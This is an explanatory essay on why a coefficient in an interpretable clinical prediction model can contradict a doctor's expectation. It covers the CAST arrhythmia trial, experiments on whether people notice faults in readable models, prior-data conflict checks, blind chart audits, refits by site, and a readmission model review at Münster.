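Even with accurate records and a large sample, a coefficient can contradict a doctor's expectation because the expectation is false. An expectation is mistaken if it is wrong about the value the coefficient would approach with correct records and unlimited patients from the same source. Chance and extraction errors can therefore make a coefficient look wrong even when the expectation is correct.

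### What a doctor can be wrong about

Some expert expectations rest on false medical beliefs. One example may be the expectation that frequent blood donors have a higher risk of low haemoglobin, since the odds ratio was 1.00 after adjustment for each donor's previous reading.

An expert's belief can also be true of other patients but not of the ones in the data. A doctor who learned about a disease before it had a good treatment may expect it to be deadlier than it now is. A specialist who sees only the worst cases may also overestimate how deadly it is, despite being right about the patients in that clinic.

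Finally, a doctor may hold a true belief about a different quantity. In the body fat example, a doctor who knows that heavier people tend to be fatter may be surprised by weight's negative coefficient, even though none of the doctor's medical beliefs need correcting.

The asthma coefficient in the Pittsburgh pneumonia models is an example of both this mistake and a spurious correlation, because the doctors' belief was about asthma's causal effect. So the causes that McInerney and colleagues list can overlap. A doctor with a mistaken expectation shouldn't always defer to the model, since a hospital choosing which patients to send home would have done better to trust the doctors.

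### Is expert error the least likely cause?

McInerney and colleagues call expert error "a less likely possibility" than the other two causes, but they don't argue for this. An obvious argument is that doctors' beliefs draw on published research, training and experience with many patients, whereas a coefficient comes from a single dataset. Randomised trials also support many of these beliefs. When a belief with that much support conflicts with a coefficient from one hospital's data, it seems sensible to doubt the coefficient.

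The evidence behind medical beliefs is a good reason to trust them, but most of it is about causal effects or raw associations. A trial showing that a drug saves lives doesn't establish the drug's coefficient in a model that also includes age, blood pressure and two other drugs. A doctor who is right about the medicine can therefore still be wrong about the coefficient, especially when the model's features carry overlapping information.

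Another problem with the argument is that people investigate only the coefficients that conflict with expectations. If a doctor states expectations about 100 coefficients and is right about 95, chance and faulty records might still push four of those 95 outside the expected range, while four of the five mistaken expectations also conflict with the fitted values. Half of the eight conflicts would then be the doctor's mistakes, despite the doctor's 95% accuracy. If messier data pushed 20 of the 95 coefficients outside the expected range, the doctor's mistakes would account for only four of 24 conflicts. The ranking is therefore more believable for CHiLL, with its noisy extracted features, than for a model built on a carefully checked registry.

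Some medical beliefs are also simply false. Clinicians have misjudged some patients' risks in intensive care studies, but the best-documented reversal comes from cardiology.

### The CAST trial

Extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers are common after a heart attack, and patients who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as flecainide and encainide suppress these beats, so many doctors in the 1980s expected the drugs to prevent sudden deaths. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested this belief by assigning patients to encainide, flecainide, a third drug, moricizine, or a placebo.

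*Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* gives the entry criteria. Patients had to have had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, at least six extra beats an hour, and no long runs of rapid beats. Their hearts also had to be pumping out no more than 55% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. The trial began in 1987, and in 1989 the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide after an interim analysis found more deaths on those drugs than on placebo, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. Echt and colleagues published the final counts for the two drugs in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months:

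| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but patients taking them had 2.5 times the odds of death. A second trial of moricizine ended early in 1992, also because of excess deaths. Doctors had correctly believed that extra beats predict death and that the drugs suppress them, but they wrongly concluded that suppressing the beats would save lives.

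An interpretable model fitted to hospital records from 1985 might have shown that taking flecainide raised the predicted risk of death. A cardiologist could have dismissed this coefficient because doctors gave the drug to patients with the most dangerous heart rhythms. That objection is reasonable for observational data and might have explained part of the coefficient, but removing the feature because of it would have discarded a correct warning. CAST could settle the question because it assigned patients to treatment at random, so apart from chance differences, the groups differed only in treatment.

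The lesson of CAST can also lead to mistaken expectations. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning against flecainide to nearly every kind of structural heart disease without relevant data. Most CAST patients had only recently had their heart attack. Only 19% had undergone a catheter procedure to reopen their arteries, and another 19% had undergone bypass surgery. A doctor who expects flecainide to harm a patient with a thickened heart muscle and healthy arteries may be applying a belief that is true only of patients like those in CAST.

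The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows that a belief can have a plausible mechanism and wide support and still be wrong about the direction of an effect. One famous reversal can't show how often doctors are wrong, though. Even a count of all reversals would be hard to interpret, because researchers tend to run trials where there is already some doubt.

### Do people notice faults in readable models?

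An expectation can expose a faulty coefficient only if someone notices the conflict. Several experiments suggest that people often don't.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some people saw the coefficients. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients, including the one that caused the error, corrected this price less than people who didn't.

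The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they learned there was a model. In the fourth, it returned for people who received no warning, but largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the displayed numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. One version of the model also had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, because that number overlaps with the counts of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers note that some participants may have taken this for a mistake. The same people could therefore have missed a real fault and objected to a harmless coefficient.

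Experience with models doesn't solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people had a high income. They had planted faults in the data, for example by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as an analyst might do with missing values. This produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions, but only four participants expressed suspicion. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5 out of 7.

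Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice a specific suspicion, and on average they still considered the model ready to use.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) report slightly more encouraging results from a small experiment. They trained an additive model of bicycle rentals on too little data, which gave it implausible curves, such as higher demand in strong winds. They warned their 42 participants that the model was imperfect and let them practise with feedback. The participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. But they identified the faulty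 stretch of a curve only about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A chatbot that answered questions about the model made no significant difference. People can apparently use common sense to improve on a model's prediction without being able to find the fault behind it.

More information about a model can increase unjustified trust in it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) asked 83 people to judge a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Participants who saw the most supporting detail, all of it accurate but irrelevant, agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. No participant fully worked out the rule, but none were shown it, so the experiment is more about misplaced trust than about reading coefficients.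 Many people may not read explanations closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), 87% of the participants who saw an attention test inside an explanation missed it, though the researchers admit they had hidden it too well.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study in which biased models made clinicians' diagnoses much less accurate. Explanations that showed the models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density, did not restore the lost accuracy. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave eight clinicians insulin recommendations for ten cases, with scrambled explanations. Correct explanations had helped the clinicians, but with scrambled ones the benefit shrank or reversed,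 especially for junior doctors. The benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the fall could have come from doctors who noticed that something was wrong and sensibly became less confident.

Neither study used a model that clinicians could read directly. A cardiologist checking five heart disease coefficients might do better than a data scientist looking at census data, but this is only a hope, and the 22 papers that repeated the reversed chest-pain labels give reason to doubt it.

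### Collecting expectations before anyone sees the model

People can usually find a reason for a result once they have seen it. In CHiLL, the radiologist marked the relevant features in advance but judged the individual coefficients for atelectasis only after seeing them. McInerney and colleagues considered this later review necessary because the advance marks were not exhaustive. In that review, they attributed the negative coefficient for apical lucency to radiologists' reporting habits. If the coefficient had been positive, the textbook mechanism, in which trapped air makes the lung collapse, would have explained it equally well. Since either sign could have been explained, the explanation is not evidence that the coefficient is right.

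The doctor should therefore state an expectation for every feature before seeing any coefficients. In a pilot study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. People who had seen a simple model's coefficients on earlier apartments gave initial estimates closer to its predictions, presumably because they had learned how much a bathroom adds to the price. Seeing half of a model's coefficients could similarly influence a doctor's stated expectations about the other half.

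A doctor asked "Does kidney disease raise the risk of death?" may answer about causes. A better question compares two patients who have the same values on every feature in the model except kidney disease. If 20 of every 100 patients like the one without kidney disease would die, how many of every 100 patients like the one with it would die? An answer of 33 implies an odds ratio of about 2, or a log odds ratio of about 0.7. If the doctor is 95% sure that the odds ratio is between 1 and 4, the standard deviation of the expectation is about 0.35 on the log scale.

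Several doctors should answer separately, since people who discuss a question first may adopt the most senior person's view. Each doctor's answer should be recorded, not just the average. Five doctors whose estimated log odds ratios range from 0.6 to 0.8 can have the same average as five whose estimates range from −0.2 to 1.6, but a coefficient of −0.3 is far more surprising to the group that agreed.

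Averaging removes only the errors that differ from doctor to doctor. Write each doctor's error as a shared part, with standard deviation s, plus an individual part, with standard deviation d. The average of n doctors then has an error with standard deviation

√(s² + d²/n)

If s is 0.3 and d is 0.4, the typical error is 0.50 for one doctor, 0.33 for ten and 0.30 for a hundred. Adding more doctors cannot bring it below 0.3. Yet an analyst who looked only at the disagreement among the hundred would calculate a standard error of 0.04. Before CAST, a poll of cardiologists would probably have produced similar false precision, because they had learned the same theory. Asking people with different training, or finding out whether the shared belief rests on a trial, helps more than polling more doctors.

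### Checking an expectation against the data

Statisticians call an expectation of this kind a prior, and have formal ways to test whether it conflicts with the data. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) traces the approach to Box, who proposed in 1980 to compare the actual data with what the prior would lead one to expect. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) explains that Box's check tests the prior and the statistical model together, so a surprising result could come from either. Evans and Moshonov (2006) separated the two by first checking the model, and then checking the prior using only a summary of the data that retains everything relevant to the unknown quantity.

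In a large sample, a logistic coefficient and its standard error are approximately such a summary. Suppose the doctor's expectation has mean m and standard deviation τ, and the fitted coefficient is b with standard error s. If the expectation were sound, b would differ from m both because the doctor is uncertain and because the sample is limited. The variances of these two sources add up, so

z = |b − m| / √(τ² + s²)

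p = 2 × (1 − Φ(z))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) gives the corresponding formula for an average. A small p means that the data lie in the tails of what the doctor's expectation would predict.

If a doctor expects a log odds ratio of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the fitted coefficient is −0.3 with a standard error of 0.2, the gap is 1.0 and its standard deviation is √(0.35² + 0.2²) = 0.403. This gives a z of about 2.5 and a p of about 0.013, so the doctor's expectation and the fitted coefficient clearly conflict.

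An analyst who skipped this check might simply combine the two sources. The standard method weights each by one over its variance, which gives the expectation a weight of 8.2 and the data a weight of 25:

(8.2 × 0.7 + 25 × (−0.3)) / (8.2 + 25) = −0.05

This is an odds ratio of 0.95, with a 95% interval from about 0.67 to 1.33. It looks like no effect, although the doctor expected the odds to double and the data suggest a reduction of about a quarter. The combined standard deviation is 0.17, smaller than that of either source. It would be the same if the doctor's estimate and the data's estimate had both been −0.05, because the formula doesn't include the gap between them.

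*The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* also cites a result that conclusions can be very sensitive to small changes in the prior when there is a conflict. This is easy to see by varying how sure the doctor is:

| Doctor's standard deviation | z | p | Combined log odds ratio | Combined odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 0.002 | +0.09 | 1.09 |
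| 0.35 | 2.5 | 0.013 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.06 | −0.16 | 0.85 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.33 | −0.26 | 0.77 |

A slightly more confident doctor would have changed the sign of the combined estimate. The table also shows that the check almost never flags a vague expectation. More data can't fix this, because with unlimited patients s falls to zero and z becomes the distance between the true coefficient and the doctor's expectation, measured in the doctor's standard deviations. The check therefore catches overconfident experts more easily than vague ones.

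There is less agreement on what to do after finding a conflict. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) says it is wrong to keep a contradicted prior unless the data are clearly sufficient to overwhelm it, and suggests replacing it with a weaker one. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* warns that avoiding conflict by making the prior more diffuse can bias the analysis. For a clinical model, changing the prior is premature until someone has looked for the cause of the conflict. The check measures only the size of the disagreement, so a reversed label or an unusual group of patients can produce the same p as a doctor's mistaken expectation.

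When a doctor states expectations about many coefficients, some will conflict with the data by chance. With 105 features, as in CHiLL's X-ray task, about five would have a p-value below 0.05 even if the doctor judged their uncertainty perfectly and the data had no faults. Thirty conflicts would suggest a general problem, such as an overconfident doctor or a bad extractor. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) describes an extension by Evans and Moshonov that tests separate parts of a prior, which can help trace the conflict to particular expectations.

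### When a language model supplies the expectation

An analyst can use a language model to generate an expected sign and numerical range for every feature's coefficient in minutes, and can specify exactly which other features to hold fixed. But the model's answers come largely from text that people wrote, and medical texts mostly discuss raw associations and causal effects. The answers may therefore describe one of these instead of the adjusted association, a mistake doctors also make.

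Asking the same model 20 times also differs from asking 20 doctors, because any bias from the model's training affects all 20 answers. Its answers vary because of randomness and the wording of the question. Using several models helps only to the extent that they learned from different material, so the error they share may be larger than the error doctors share.

Even an expectation collected before the fit may not be independent of the data. A language model may have learned from papers about the same public dataset, including those that explained the reversed chest-pain labels in the UCI data. If the same model extracts the features and states the expectations, misunderstanding a medical term could affect both tasks, and the coefficient might then match the expectation because both are wrong. Language models can also readily write an explanation for either sign, so their explanations of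 a coefficient they have already been shown are weak evidence.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the language model more narrowly, to propose rules for a bedside checklist. Ordinary code then accepts or rejects each rule according to how it performs on patient data. A false belief does little damage in this system, because a rule that doesn't predict the outcome is unlikely to be accepted. But a rule based on a spurious correlation could easily be accepted if it is plausible enough for the language model to propose and also fits the hospital's records.

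## Telling the causes apart

Reviewers can distinguish the possible causes of an implausible coefficient by correcting the data or changing the model and checking how the coefficient responds. If extraction errors produced the unexpected sign, it should change once reviewers correct the values extracted from the charts, but it should stay the same if the doctor's expectation was wrong.

The confidence interval should be checked first, because if chance is enough to explain the coefficient, there may be no other cause to find. Chart review is slow, but it should come before any comparison between hospitals, because differences in their software's errors can easily look like differences in care.

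A recent bladder cancer study shows how much such tests can establish. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) predicted whether the cancer would return in 435 patients from BOXIT, a British trial. It returned in 45% of patients at stage Ta, where the tumour is confined to the bladder's lining, but in only 28% at stage T1, where it has grown into the layer beneath. It returned in 19% of patients with carcinoma in situ, a flat tumour that doctors regard as aggressive. Doctors expect the opposite pattern, with more advanced tumours returning more often.

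### The interval and the sign's stability

If a coefficient's confidence interval includes values the doctor would have accepted, the best response may be to collect data from more patients. Penalised models such as the lasso don't come with ordinary confidence intervals, so analysts often refit them on resampled data and count how often the coefficient keeps the same sign.

The meaning of that count depends on the kind of resampling. A bootstrap resample draws as many patients as the original data contain, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The coefficient then varies around its original value by about one standard error. Cross-validation typically refits the model on 80% of the patients at a time. Those refits share most of their patients, so the coefficient varies by only √(1/0.8 − 1) = 0.5 standard errors.

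| Coefficient's distance from zero, in standard errors | Sign holds in bootstrap resamples | Sign holds in 80% subsamples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 84% |
| 1 | 84% | 97.7% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 97.7% | over 99.9% |

Abbas and colleagues refitted a logistic regression on 50 such subsamples. The coefficient for carcinoma in situ was negative in all 50, the one for tumour grade in 47 and the one for stage in 41. Even negative coefficients in all 50 subsamples are not conclusive, because a coefficient one and a half standard errors below zero would usually give the same result, and its 95% interval would include zero. The 41 for stage suggests a coefficient only about half a standard error below zero. The raw difference between stages is much stronger evidence. Among patients without carcinoma in situ, the cancer returned in 47% at stage Ta and 28% at T1, a gap too large to be explained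 by chance. The association is therefore real, but the data don't show how much of it is attributable to stage once the model includes 17 other features.

Stability across resamples also can't reveal a chance pattern in the original sample, because the pattern carries over into every resample. Liu and Yang (2026) showed this in *Computation, not weight access* with simulated brain haemorrhage patients, whose true risks they had set. They trained three small neural networks on bootstrap resamples of one cohort, and all three learned a negative combined effect of the same two laboratory values (−0.55, −0.57 and −0.85), although the simulation had no such effect.

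Resampling keeps the list of features fixed as well. Leamer (2015), in *S values Conventional measures of the sturdiness of the signs regression coefficients*, separates uncertainty about the sample from uncertainty about which features belong in the model. For the second kind, he gives a theorem about linear regression that uses each coefficient's t-value, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. Dropping one feature can't reverse the sign of another feature whose t-value is larger in absolute value. In the earlier pair of overlapping features, A had a coefficient of −0.28 and B had 0.72, with equal standard errors, so dropping A can't reverse B's sign. Dropping B could reverse A's sign, and it does change A's coefficient to +0.30.

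A surprising sign might be due to a correlated feature in the model. If the sign reverses when that feature is removed, the doctor who expected the opposite sign was probably thinking of the association without adjustment for it. The reversal is not a reason to leave the feature out. *Estimated Parameters Do Not Get the "Wrong Sign" Due To Collinearity* argues that a sign can be wrong because of correlation with an omitted feature, but not because of correlation among the included ones.

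### A blind chart audit

In a chart audit, reviewers read a sample of patients' records and write down the true value of the feature. They should not see the extracted value or the coefficient, since a reviewer who expects kidney disease to be more common among patients who died may read an ambiguous note to fit that expectation. Hiding the outcome is harder, because the chart of a patient who died usually shows it. A colleague can first remove any notes written after the time of the model's prediction, which the model shouldn't use either.

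Reviewers who check only the recorded "yes" values can find false alarms but not missed cases. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) proposes reviewing every "yes" when there are few of them, plus a planned sample of the "no" values. The sample of "no" values is needed to detect errors like the one in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. Every "yes" in that example was correct, but the extractor missed a condition mainly in patients who died, which lowered the odds ratio from 3.86 to 0.86.

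It is better still to sample by both outcome and recorded value. Suppose reviewers read up to 50 charts from each of the four groups in that example and find the expected number of missed cases:

| Outcome and recorded value | Patients | Charts to review | Truly have the condition | Weight per chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died, "yes" | 18 | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| Died, "no" | 122 | 50 | 17 | 2.44 |
| Survived, "yes" | 126 | 50 | 50 | 2.52 |
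| Survived, "no" | 734 | 50 | 1 | 14.68 |

The weight is the number of patients each chart represents. Among the patients who died, an estimated 18 + 17 × 2.44 = 59.5 had the condition and 80.5 did not. Among the survivors, the figures are 140.7 and 719.3. The odds ratio is (59.5 × 719.3) / (80.5 × 140.7) = 3.8, close to the truth. Without the weights, the odds ratio from the 168 charts would be (35 × 49) / (33 × 51) = 1.02, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the condition doesn't matter.

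In *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification*, Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues (2023) could measure how much balanced sampling helps because, unusually, an HIV clinic in Nashville had already checked every chart. They studied 2,012 patients. The feature was whether a patient had never taken HIV drugs before joining the clinic, and the outcome was an AIDS-defining illness within a year of starting the drugs. The odds ratio was 0.73 in the unchecked records and 1.03 in the checked ones. The coefficient changed from negative to positive, though neither value is clearly different from zero.

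They then repeatedly drew audits of 200 charts from these data. The standard error of the log odds ratio was 0.996 with random sampling, and the calculation failed or gave unstable results in 118 of 1,000 attempts, because a random audit includes only about 16 patients with a recorded illness. Balancing the sample across the four combinations of recorded outcome and feature reduced the standard error to 0.396. A random audit would need roughly six times as many charts to match this precision. Checking every patient's chart gave a standard error of 0.260.

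The outcome needs checking too. In a related sample of 1,595 patients from the same clinic, *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators* reports that only 35% of the recorded AIDS-defining illnesses were real, while the records of who had died contained no errors. Errors in the records of a few influential patients can distort a result. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* reports that a few deaths in the emergency department had a large effect on estimated mortality, and recommends reviewing the extreme cases.

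An audit that stops early can produce a misleading coefficient. In *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (Lotspeich, Kedar and colleagues, 2025), four auditors reviewed the charts of 100 out of 1,000 patients in stages. The model related an index of general ill health, built from ten measurements, to hospital or emergency visits. Before the audit, each additional unhealthy measurement multiplied the estimated odds of a visit by 1.10. The refitted model gave 1.21 after 52 charts, with an interval from 1.17 to 1.25, but 1.12 after all 100, well outside that interval.

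If the corrected values bring the coefficient into the range the doctor expected, extraction error is the likely cause. If they don't, the cause is probably something else, provided the audit also covered the features that overlap with the suspicious one. Correcting one column at a time shows which column was responsible. McInerney and colleagues couldn't tell this for CHiLL because they replaced all of its extracted features with diagnosis codes at once.

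### Refits by site, period and treatment

After checking the values, the analyst can fit the same model separately for each hospital, period and major patient group. Opposite signs at two hospitals can be weak evidence that the true coefficients differ. If the coefficient is −0.3 at one hospital and +0.2 at the other, each with a standard error of 0.2, the difference of 0.5 has a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. The p-value is 0.08, so the true coefficients may be the same.

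Even a clear difference between sites doesn't identify its cause. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* lists many reasons why a predictor's effect may vary between sites, including differences in equipment, cut-offs, timing, measurement error and treatment. In *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*, the coefficient for D-dimer, a blood clot marker, varied widely between sites. The sites had measured it by different methods and reduced the results to high or low, so the variation probably comes more from differences in testing than from differences between patients.

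When a surprising relationship doesn't hold in other data, it may well be noise. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on stroke patients who had entered a large international trial by March 1995. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, then queried the models and listed 601 relationships that medical knowledge would not predict. Only 11% of these held in patients who entered the trial later, not much more than the 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features that did. All 17 of the well-established relationships held. A relationship counted as holding if its sign was the same and its 95% interval excluded zero, so some weak but genuine relationships will have failed.

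Liu and Yang also refitted the models for the later patients, leaving out one country at a time. Every relationship that had held so far kept its sign, so this check eliminated none. This is unsurprising because leaving out one country usually keeps most of the patients, as the 80% subsamples did. Fitting the model separately in each country would be a harder test, but many countries would have too few patients.

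Adding a treatment to the model works only if some similar patients went without it. In the invented pneumonia example, where intensive care made asthma look protective, the comparison would depend entirely on the 10% of asthmatics who did not receive intensive care, and they may be unusual in other ways. The comparison would be impossible if every asthmatic had received it.

To check timestamps, the analyst compares the time of each recorded value with the model's intended prediction time, removes any later values, and refits the model. According to *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), researchers rarely use interpretable models to enforce this kind of rule, particularly with clinical text. Abbas and colleagues did apply it to their bladder cancer data, leaving out the number of doses in the first course of treatment. Patients whose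 cancer returns early stop the course early, so a short course would have looked like a cause of recurrence.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to explain the reversed stage pattern. They had excluded 37 patients who had no recurrence but less than two years of follow-up, which might have distorted the comparison. Putting these patients back changed the hazard ratio for a higher stage (like an odds ratio, but for how soon the cancer returns) only from 0.58 to 0.59. They conclude that this rules out selection bias, but it rules out only bias from that exclusion. BOXIT enrolled only patients at intermediate or high risk, so someone with a stage Ta tumour presumably needed another risk factor to be enrolled, such as several tumours or frequent recurrences. That could make the Ta patients unusually likely to relapse.

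They favour the explanation that patients with worse tumours got more intensive treatment, but they couldn't test it because the trial had no measure of treatment intensity that was sufficiently independent of disease severity. In PHOTO, another British trial, the cancer also returned less often at stage T1 than at Ta, which makes chance an even less likely explanation. This result does little to distinguish between the other explanations, since a second trial with similar entry rules and treatment would reproduce the same spurious correlation.

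### Evidence about the expectation itself

The refits all test the coefficient. The doctor's belief also needs testing against evidence from outside the dataset, ideally a study of similar patients that predicts the same outcome and adjusts for similar features. A randomised trial is better evidence about causes, but it doesn't settle what the coefficient should be.

The outside evidence on bladder cancer is mixed. Abbas and colleagues cite earlier research on patients who received long-term BCG, a treatment that uses weakened bacteria to provoke an immune response in the bladder. In those patients, the number of tumours and the rate of previous recurrences predicted recurrence, while stage and grade predicted progression and death. Doctors who expect a higher stage to raise the risk of recurrence may therefore be applying to recurrence what is true of progression. However, stage is a risk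 factor for recurrence in the standard European risk tables. Even if doctors are confusing the two outcomes, that would explain why the coefficient isn't positive, but not why it is negative.

After these tests, the cause of the bladder cancer pattern is still uncertain. Treatment, enrolment rules and a partly mistaken expectation could each contribute. Abbas and colleagues couldn't check treatment intensity, which would have been the most informative thing to know.

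This table summarises what each cause would usually lead one to see:

| Test | Chance | Extraction error | Spurious correlation | Mistaken expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval and resamples | Wide interval, unstable sign | Often a stable sign | Often a stable sign | Often a stable sign |
| Refit with checked values | Little change | Moves towards the expectation | Little change | Little change |
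| Refit at another site or in another period | Often reverses | May reverse if the software or notes differ | May reverse if care or admissions differ | Sign holds |
| Treatments added, late values removed | Little change | Little change | Often moves towards the expectation | Little change, unless the belief was about a causal effect |
| Outside evidence | Supports the expectation | Supports the expectation | Supports the expectation, at least as a belief about causes | Contradicts it, or concerns another quantity |

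### One fever, several explanations

The newborn data, in which fever during labour seemed to protect against acidosis, show how one oddity can fit several explanations. The table sets each change that restored the expected sign, at least for some of the women, beside the cause it seems to support:

| Change | Odds ratio for fever | 95% interval | Cause it seems to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.68 to 1.08 | |
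| Raise the threshold from 37.8°C to 38.5°C | 1.43 | 0.99 to 2.08 | Misclassification |
| Add caesarean delivery | 1.08 | 0.86 to 1.34 | Treatment |
| Only women without an epidural | 3.16 | 2.16 to 4.64 | Differences between groups |
| Only women with an epidural | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.64 | Differences between groups |

Chance could also explain the original coefficient. It is about 1.3 standard errors below zero, so if fever had no association with acidosis, one sample in ten would make fever look at least this protective.

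If several changes each give a coefficient the expected sign, they can't each be the whole explanation. They might all contribute, or the sign might be so weakly determined that almost any change would reverse it. If each reasonable change has a 20% chance of producing the expected sign whatever the real cause, an analyst who tries five independent changes has a 67% chance of getting that sign at least once.

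Of the three results, only the epidural split is hard to explain by chance, because the odds ratios for the two groups differ by nearly eight standard errors. But the split does little to solve the problem, since fever looks more protective among women with an epidural than it did at the start. Epidurals can raise a woman's temperature, which might explain why fever is harmless in this group, but not why it would halve the odds of acidosis.

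A better approach is to work out what else should be true if each explanation is correct. If the threshold explains the unexpected sign, women between 37.8°C and 38.5°C should have no more acidosis than women with a normal temperature, while women above 38.5°C should have more. If caesareans explain it, fever should look more harmful at hospitals that perform fewer of them. Either prediction could fail even though the corresponding change restored the expected sign.

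Methodologists have compiled long lists of causes for analysts to check. *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* (Kennedy, 2005) provides one for economists, among whom the problem is apparently common. A list for prediction models has six causes: chance, misclassification, selection of patients, confounding (where an omitted factor affects both the feature and the outcome), treatment effects and differences between groups. Such lists are helpful, but the one for prediction models omits mistaken expectations. An analyst who takes it as complete will keep changing the model until the coefficient's sign matches what the doctor expected.

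### Updating on the results

Since no single test is decisive, it helps to put rough probabilities on the causes and revise them after each result. By Bayes' rule, each cause's new probability is its old probability multiplied by the chance of the observed result if that cause were the true one, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose the interval has already made chance an unlikely explanation. The analyst starts with a 40% probability of an extraction error, 45% of a spurious correlation and 15% of a mistaken expectation. All figures here are invented. The coefficient keeps its sign when the model is refitted with checked values, and the same sign appears at a second hospital.

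| | Extraction error | Spurious correlation | Mistaken expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Chance that the sign survives checked values | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the audit | 7% | 70% | 23% |
| Chance that the sign holds at the second hospital | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability after both tests | 5% | 48% | 48% |

For extraction error, the product is 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04. The other two products are 0.405 and 0.135, so the total is 0.58, and 0.04 / 0.58 is 7%. The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding. An extraction error could survive the audit because reviewers read only a sample of charts and may have skipped an overlapping feature.

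A mistaken expectation began as the least likely cause and is now as likely as a spurious correlation. Reading more charts would not help separate these two remaining causes. To tell them apart, the analyst could, for example, add treatments to the model or look for outside evidence about the doctor's belief.

The result depends on the choice of second hospital. The 0.3 chance that a spurious sign reappears assumes that this hospital treats or admits patients differently from the first. If both follow the same guidelines, the chance might be 0.8. The final probabilities would then be 3%, 71% and 27%, so the analyst would have learned very little from the second test. A hospital with different practices is more informative, even if its data are harder to get.

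The calculation also assumes that exactly one cause is at work and that the two results are independent once the cause is known. Neither assumption is quite true, because the asthma coefficient involved both a spurious correlation and a mistaken expectation, and two hospitals may use the same faulty software. The numbers are best used to decide what to test next.

### The Münster readmission model

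Few teams have inspected a whole clinical model and reported how the inspection went. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) did so at University Hospital Münster in Germany, in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*. They used data from 15,589 intensive care stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Their additive model had 80 risk curves for single features and five risk surfaces for pairs of features.

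Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed beforehand on four possible reasons to remove a curve: it might encode an unfair disparity in care, reflect an artefact of how the hospital collected the data, contradict medical knowledge, or be impossible to interpret. They reviewed all 85 items in four hours, about three minutes each.

| Problem | Items with the problem | Of these, removed |
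|---|---|---|
| Disparity in care | 0 | 0 |
| Data artefact | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Not interpretable | 17 | 10 |

The team found problems with 33 items, some of which had more than one, and removed 18, including all five surfaces. They kept an item if its problem was doubtful or affected few patients, so seven apparent contradictions of medical knowledge stayed in the model.

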